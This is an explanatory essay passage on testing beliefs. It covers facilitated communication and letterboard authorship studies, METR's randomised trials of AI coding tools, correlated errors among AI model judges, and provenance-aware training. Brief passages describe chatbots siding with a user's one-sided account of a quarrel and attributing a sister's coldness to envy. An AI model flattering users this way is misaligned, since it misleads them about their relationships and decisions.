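Everyday conversations are like the trials in which both people saw the same picture, because helpers and clients usually know many of the same things. When both know the answer, a correct response is equally likely whoever is writing, so its likelihood ratio is 1. To find out who was writing, the researchers had to give the client information that the helper lacked.

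Staff who were unfamiliar with the method judged the answers. In 180 trials, they found no clearly correct answer that the client alone could have supplied. When the helper and client saw different pictures, the only correct names were for pictures the helper had seen, according to the study's abstract, reproduced by SUNY Cortland. The clients could not do the task without a helper's support. Wheeler and colleagues concluded that the helpers had unknowingly determined the words.

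The result devastated the helpers, who had never discovered their own part in the typing during regular sessions. Wheeler and colleagues explained why they would "expect little disconfirmation" from messages obtained through the method itself.

A study by Eberlin and colleagues, also from 1993, had a similar result. They tested 21 clients without a helper, then with one, and again after 20 hours of training. During the tests with helpers, screening kept the helpers from hearing the questions or seeing the pictures. Some helpers reported new abilities in their clients during the training sessions, but no client showed unexpected literacy in the tests.

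Defenders of the method replied that autistic people have trouble finding words, especially under pressure, and that tests make them anxious. Anxiety could explain a blank answer or a wrong word, but not why the typed answers named pictures that only the helpers had seen. *Controlled Studies* describes another experiment, with 11 pairs, that resembled ordinary therapy sessions in familiar surroundings. The typed answers were correct when the helper knew the answer, but only three were correct or partly correct when the helper didn't know it or couldn't see the keyboard. The surroundings were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference.

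These experiments don't rule out that some people who have used the method can write. ASHA's *Facilitated Communication*, a 2018 statement by the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association, excludes people who type without a helper's influence. But it calls facilitated communication "a discredited technique that should not be used". It adds that the method has led to false allegations of sexual abuse and taken time and money away from ways of communicating that work.

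### The letterboard methods

In two newer methods, the rapid prompting method and Spelling to Communicate, the helper usually holds up a letterboard and encourages the person with words and gestures instead of supporting the person's arm. The helper could still influence the choice of letters, for example by moving the board slightly. But the experiments of the early 1990s tested a different method, so they give reason to suspect such influence in the newer methods but don't show that it occurs.

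In *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate*, Schlosser, Shane and colleagues (2026) searched for studies that could show who writes the messages produced with these methods, and found none that met their criteria. They recommend that people stop using the methods until such studies show that they are valid. The search turned up 5,856 publications that mention the methods, according to The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods*.

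One test was nearly published in 2018, but the journal withdrew it after the mother who had acted as her son's helper revoked her consent. She said it had compromised her identity. An abstract still online reports that the researchers found no evidence of authentic communication. The study tested only one pair, so it could not have settled much.

Vikram Jaswal, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, objects that the review left out other kinds of evidence, such as eye-tracking. In a 2020 study, *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication*, he and his colleagues recorded where letterboard users looked. The Transmitter reports that the users looked at each letter for about half a second before pointing to it. The researchers argued that the speed, accuracy and timing indicated that the users were choosing letters themselves, not following the helper's cues.

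This is some evidence against a simple kind of cueing, in which the user waits for a signal and then points. But someone who had picked up a subtler cue might also look at a letter before pointing to it. The study didn't test whether users could convey something their helpers didn't know.

A later study, *Jaswal et al. (2024)*, found signs that some minimally verbal autistic people are familiar with written language, based on how they tapped letters on a tablet. The study says it did not try to evaluate whether letterboard messages are authentic. Howard Shane of Boston Children's Hospital, one of the reviewers, argues that people who can tap letters without a helper should be able to communicate that way.

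Jaswal and colleagues avoid tests like Wheeler's, arguing in Jaswal Lab's *Video Abstract, Summary and FAQs* that such tests may not suit non-speaking autistic people. Advocates have called the tests unethical because they make people anxious. Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Why we need to study assisted methods to teach typing* that "more message passing studies are not what we have in mind" and that a randomised experiment would be premature.

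A test can underestimate people. To check for this, researchers could mix questions whose answers the helper knows with questions whose answers the helper doesn't know, all in the same relaxed session. If a person correctly answers only the questions the helper knows, the session itself isn't preventing correct answers. David Amaral, who edits the journal that published the commentary, thinks some people may benefit from these methods, especially those who go on to spell independently. He calls such tests a very reasonable strategy, provided they include enough people to show whether the methods work for some and not for others.

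Most professional bodies are unconvinced. ASHA's *Rapid Prompting Method* (2018) does not recommend the method. *Facilitated Communication and Rapid Prompting Method*, which the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities readopted in May 2026, supports neither method. It lists eight other organisations that don't support them and one that does, the Autism National Committee (AutCom). AutCom's *Right to Communicate for People with Limited or No Speech* (2023) calls these approaches "accepted and valid". The Autistic Self Advocacy Network also opposes ASHA's statements, calling them dehumanizing and noting that ASHA developed them without collaborating with self-advocates.

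Yet the methods are spreading. More than 100 clinics and schools teach them, according to the Transmitter, and *MAHA's Treatments for Autism* (Allen, 2026) reports that the US health secretary's new autism panel champions them. One popular podcast claims that spellers are telepathic. A believer in telepathy would count it as a success if a speller typed the name of a picture that only the helper had seen.

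Whichever result their families expect, a fair test is more valuable to the spellers because both possible errors are serious. People could make decisions about a speller's life based on a helper's words, or they could disbelieve a speller who has no other way to communicate.

### Feeling faster

The helpers misjudged who was typing, which is hard to observe directly. People can also misjudge how long a task takes, even when they could time it. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised experiment to test whether AI tools saved software developers time (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025).

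Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks, most of which took an hour or two, in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models of early 2025.

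The table converts the results into times for a task that would take an hour without AI.

| | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 46 minutes |
| Forecast by experts in economics | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by experts in machine learning | 37 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 48 minutes |
| Measured | 71 minutes |

The developers finished the experiment still believing that AI had reduced the time they spent on tasks by about 20%, when it had increased it by 19%. Each developer did a task only once, with or without AI, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way.

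The researchers decided what to measure before the coin toss. Some earlier studies counted lines of code or submitted changes, but AI can increase both without getting more work done. The experiment was not blind, because developers knew when they were using AI, and they reported their own times. If this biased their reports, it probably favoured the tools they believed in.

The true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. The result also concerns experts working on large projects they already knew well. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might help in other settings and that later models might help in this one.

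METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI among ten developers from the first experiment and 4% less among 47 new ones. Both results were compatible with no effect, and METR considered them unreliable. Some developers had refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Cutting pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made this worse.

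Such choices can hide a large benefit. Suppose AI cuts half of a developer's tasks from ten hours to one and makes no difference to the rest. If she submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the experiment will show no benefit. The developers' faith in AI therefore probably biased this check against AI. METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but it could not say by how much.

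In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first experiment. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase. The survey can't show how much AI helped, but it does show that people gave much higher estimates for speed than for value.

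### When five opinions count as one

Someone who can't run an experiment may consult several sources and see whether they agree. Agreement is strong evidence only if the sources would tend to make different mistakes. Suppose *n* equally accurate sources each estimate a number, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average is then (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times the variance of one source's error. With independent sources it would be 1/*n*, so the *n* sources are worth only

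*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Five AI assistants whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 count as 5/4.2, or about 1.2.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number of 5 sources | Effective number of 100 sources |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, however many sources a person consults. As a rough illustration, suppose one assistant's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 2. Five independent opinions would multiply the odds by 32 and raise a person's belief from 50% to 97%. If the five count as only 1.2 independent opinions, they would raise it to about 70%.

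Language models share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI models judging the same set of about 1,000 items. By the formula, the panel was worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. In about half of these shared mistakes, the models reported a contradiction where there was none.

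Models from different companies may not be independent checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. No public information explained the connection. More accurate models also tended to have more strongly correlated errors. A panel of newer models may therefore be right more often, but their agreement may add less evidence beyond a single model's answer.

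The user can be a shared source of error too. If a woman gives five chatbots the same one-sided account of a quarrel with her sister, all five may agree with her because of what she left out. Even five unrelated human advisers could make the same mistake.

### Keeping track of repeats

Reports that look independent sometimes come from one observation. For example, a chatbot summarises a claim, a user quotes the summary to a friend, and the friend repeats it to the chatbot. In the model by Qiu and colleagues, evidence gained weight this way as it passed between a chatbot and its users.

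In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to count each observation only once. They wrote artificial sets of reports about yes-or-no questions, such as whether a server was secure. Each report stated whether its observation was new or repeated and, if repeated, which report it came from, so the researchers could calculate exactly how confident a perfect reasoner would be.

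They then trained the models on matched sets of reports. If two sets differed only in repeated reports, the model had to give the same answer to both. If a set contained a new observation, the model's confidence had to change by the right amount, however many repeats had come before it.

After eight repeats, models with ordinary training on the same task changed their odds by a factor of about 3 on average, enough to move a belief from 50% to about 74%. With the new training, the change was enough to move it only to 52 or 53%. A model could have produced this smaller change by ignoring all later reports, so Huang and colleagues compared repeats with new observations that had the same author and result. The models still responded to the new observations.

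Huang and colleagues also simulated a feedback loop in which more people repeated a model's claim when the model was more confident. The simulation used simple rules in place of people. The new training reduced the resulting errors by 65 to 91%, depending on the model and the measure.

The main limitation is that the models received a correct record of where every report came from. Real summaries and conversations seldom include such a record, and the models did not learn to reconstruct it. The method would be most useful where software can keep the record, for instance by labelling the passages in a shared document that came from a chatbot.

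### Why people go without checks

Good checks can be expensive. METR's first experiment took developers roughly 490 hours, which cost about $74,000 at $150 an hour. METR expects such experiments to cost more as AI improves, because doing the same tasks without it will take comparatively longer. A person choosing between two chatbots is unlikely to spend anywhere near that much.

Checks also take time, and people may adopt a method long before the results arrive. Education Week (1992) described educators who were comfortable using facilitated communication before scientists had validated it. If a method works, people who wait for the results go without its benefits in the meantime. But once families have built their lives around a method, they will find an unfavourable result much harder to accept. An AI tool may be out of date before researchers have finished testing it.

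Sometimes people can't agree on what to measure. METR's survey gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive display of her data. The display would have taken her far longer to build without AI, but it isn't very important for her project, so a measure of speed would show a much larger benefit from AI than a measure of value would.

The people best placed to run a check may have little reason to. If a clinic's clients already trust its method, a favourable result will attract few new clients, while an unfavourable one could force the clinic to close. This is true even if everyone at the clinic is honest and expects the method to pass. Independent researchers have less to lose, but they often need cooperation from the organisation they are checking.

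Finally, users may reject a result that they dislike. A parent who accepts that a helper wrote their child's messages could lose years of remembered conversations. Developers in METR's first experiment had much less at stake, but one of them, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, also gave reasons not to rely on the result for long. A reader replied that this sounded like a search for excuses.

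One of the developer's reasons was sound, however. Developers might hold back important tasks for fear of having to do them without AI, and METR later found this problem in its second experiment. It responded by planning shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. A reasonable objection usually suggests a better test, as this one did, whereas an excuse would apply to any test the source failed. Agreeing on the test beforehand also helps, though Carlson did this with respected astrologers and people still disputed how to count the results.

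### What one person can do

The easiest check is to write down one's own answer before asking for guidance. A house buyer who does this before looking at an online valuation will also know how much the valuation changed her estimate.

Someone testing a source that makes predictions can keep a dated list of them, including what would count as a miss. Suppose she records ten predictions about events that neither she nor the source can affect, and a guesser would get each one right half the time. A source that is right 80% of the time has a 68% chance of getting at least eight right, while a guesser has a 5.5% chance, so that result is about 12 times as likely from the source as from the guesser. She must decide beforehand to count all ten, including any she later wants to call unclear.

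Someone who wants to know whether a tool saves time can time 20 similar tasks, tossing a coin before each to decide whether to use the tool. This will reveal only large effects. If task times typically vary by ten minutes, the difference between the averages of two groups of ten will have a standard error of about 4.5 minutes, so a difference of less than nine minutes could easily be luck. But if a person feels twice as fast with the tool and is right, hour-long tasks should show a difference of about 30 minutes.

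Someone consulting a chatbot can open a new conversation without saying which answer she hopes for, as Brooks did before Gemini rejected his theory. She can also use the ELEPHANT test's method and describe a quarrel as if she were the other person. If the chatbot still favours her real side, that is some evidence that she was right, though she still chose which facts to include. Before counting a second opinion as independent, she can ask where it came from.

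Families considering a letterboard can ask whether the supporting research includes blinded tests, a question the National Autism Center (2026) recommends. Families who already use one could try a gentle test at home. A friend shows the speller something while the usual helper is out of the room, then the helper returns and asks what it was. Several relaxed attempts, mixed with questions whose answers the helper knows, would be fairer than a single attempt.

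Many decisions happen only once and leave nothing to count or time. The woman whose chatbot blamed her sister's coldness on envy can't test that explanation by tossing a coin or tallying similar cases. But she can ask her sister what is wrong, and should do so before the chatbot's explanation changes how she treats her sister. Her sister may not answer frankly, but she knows things about her own life that the chatbot was never told.
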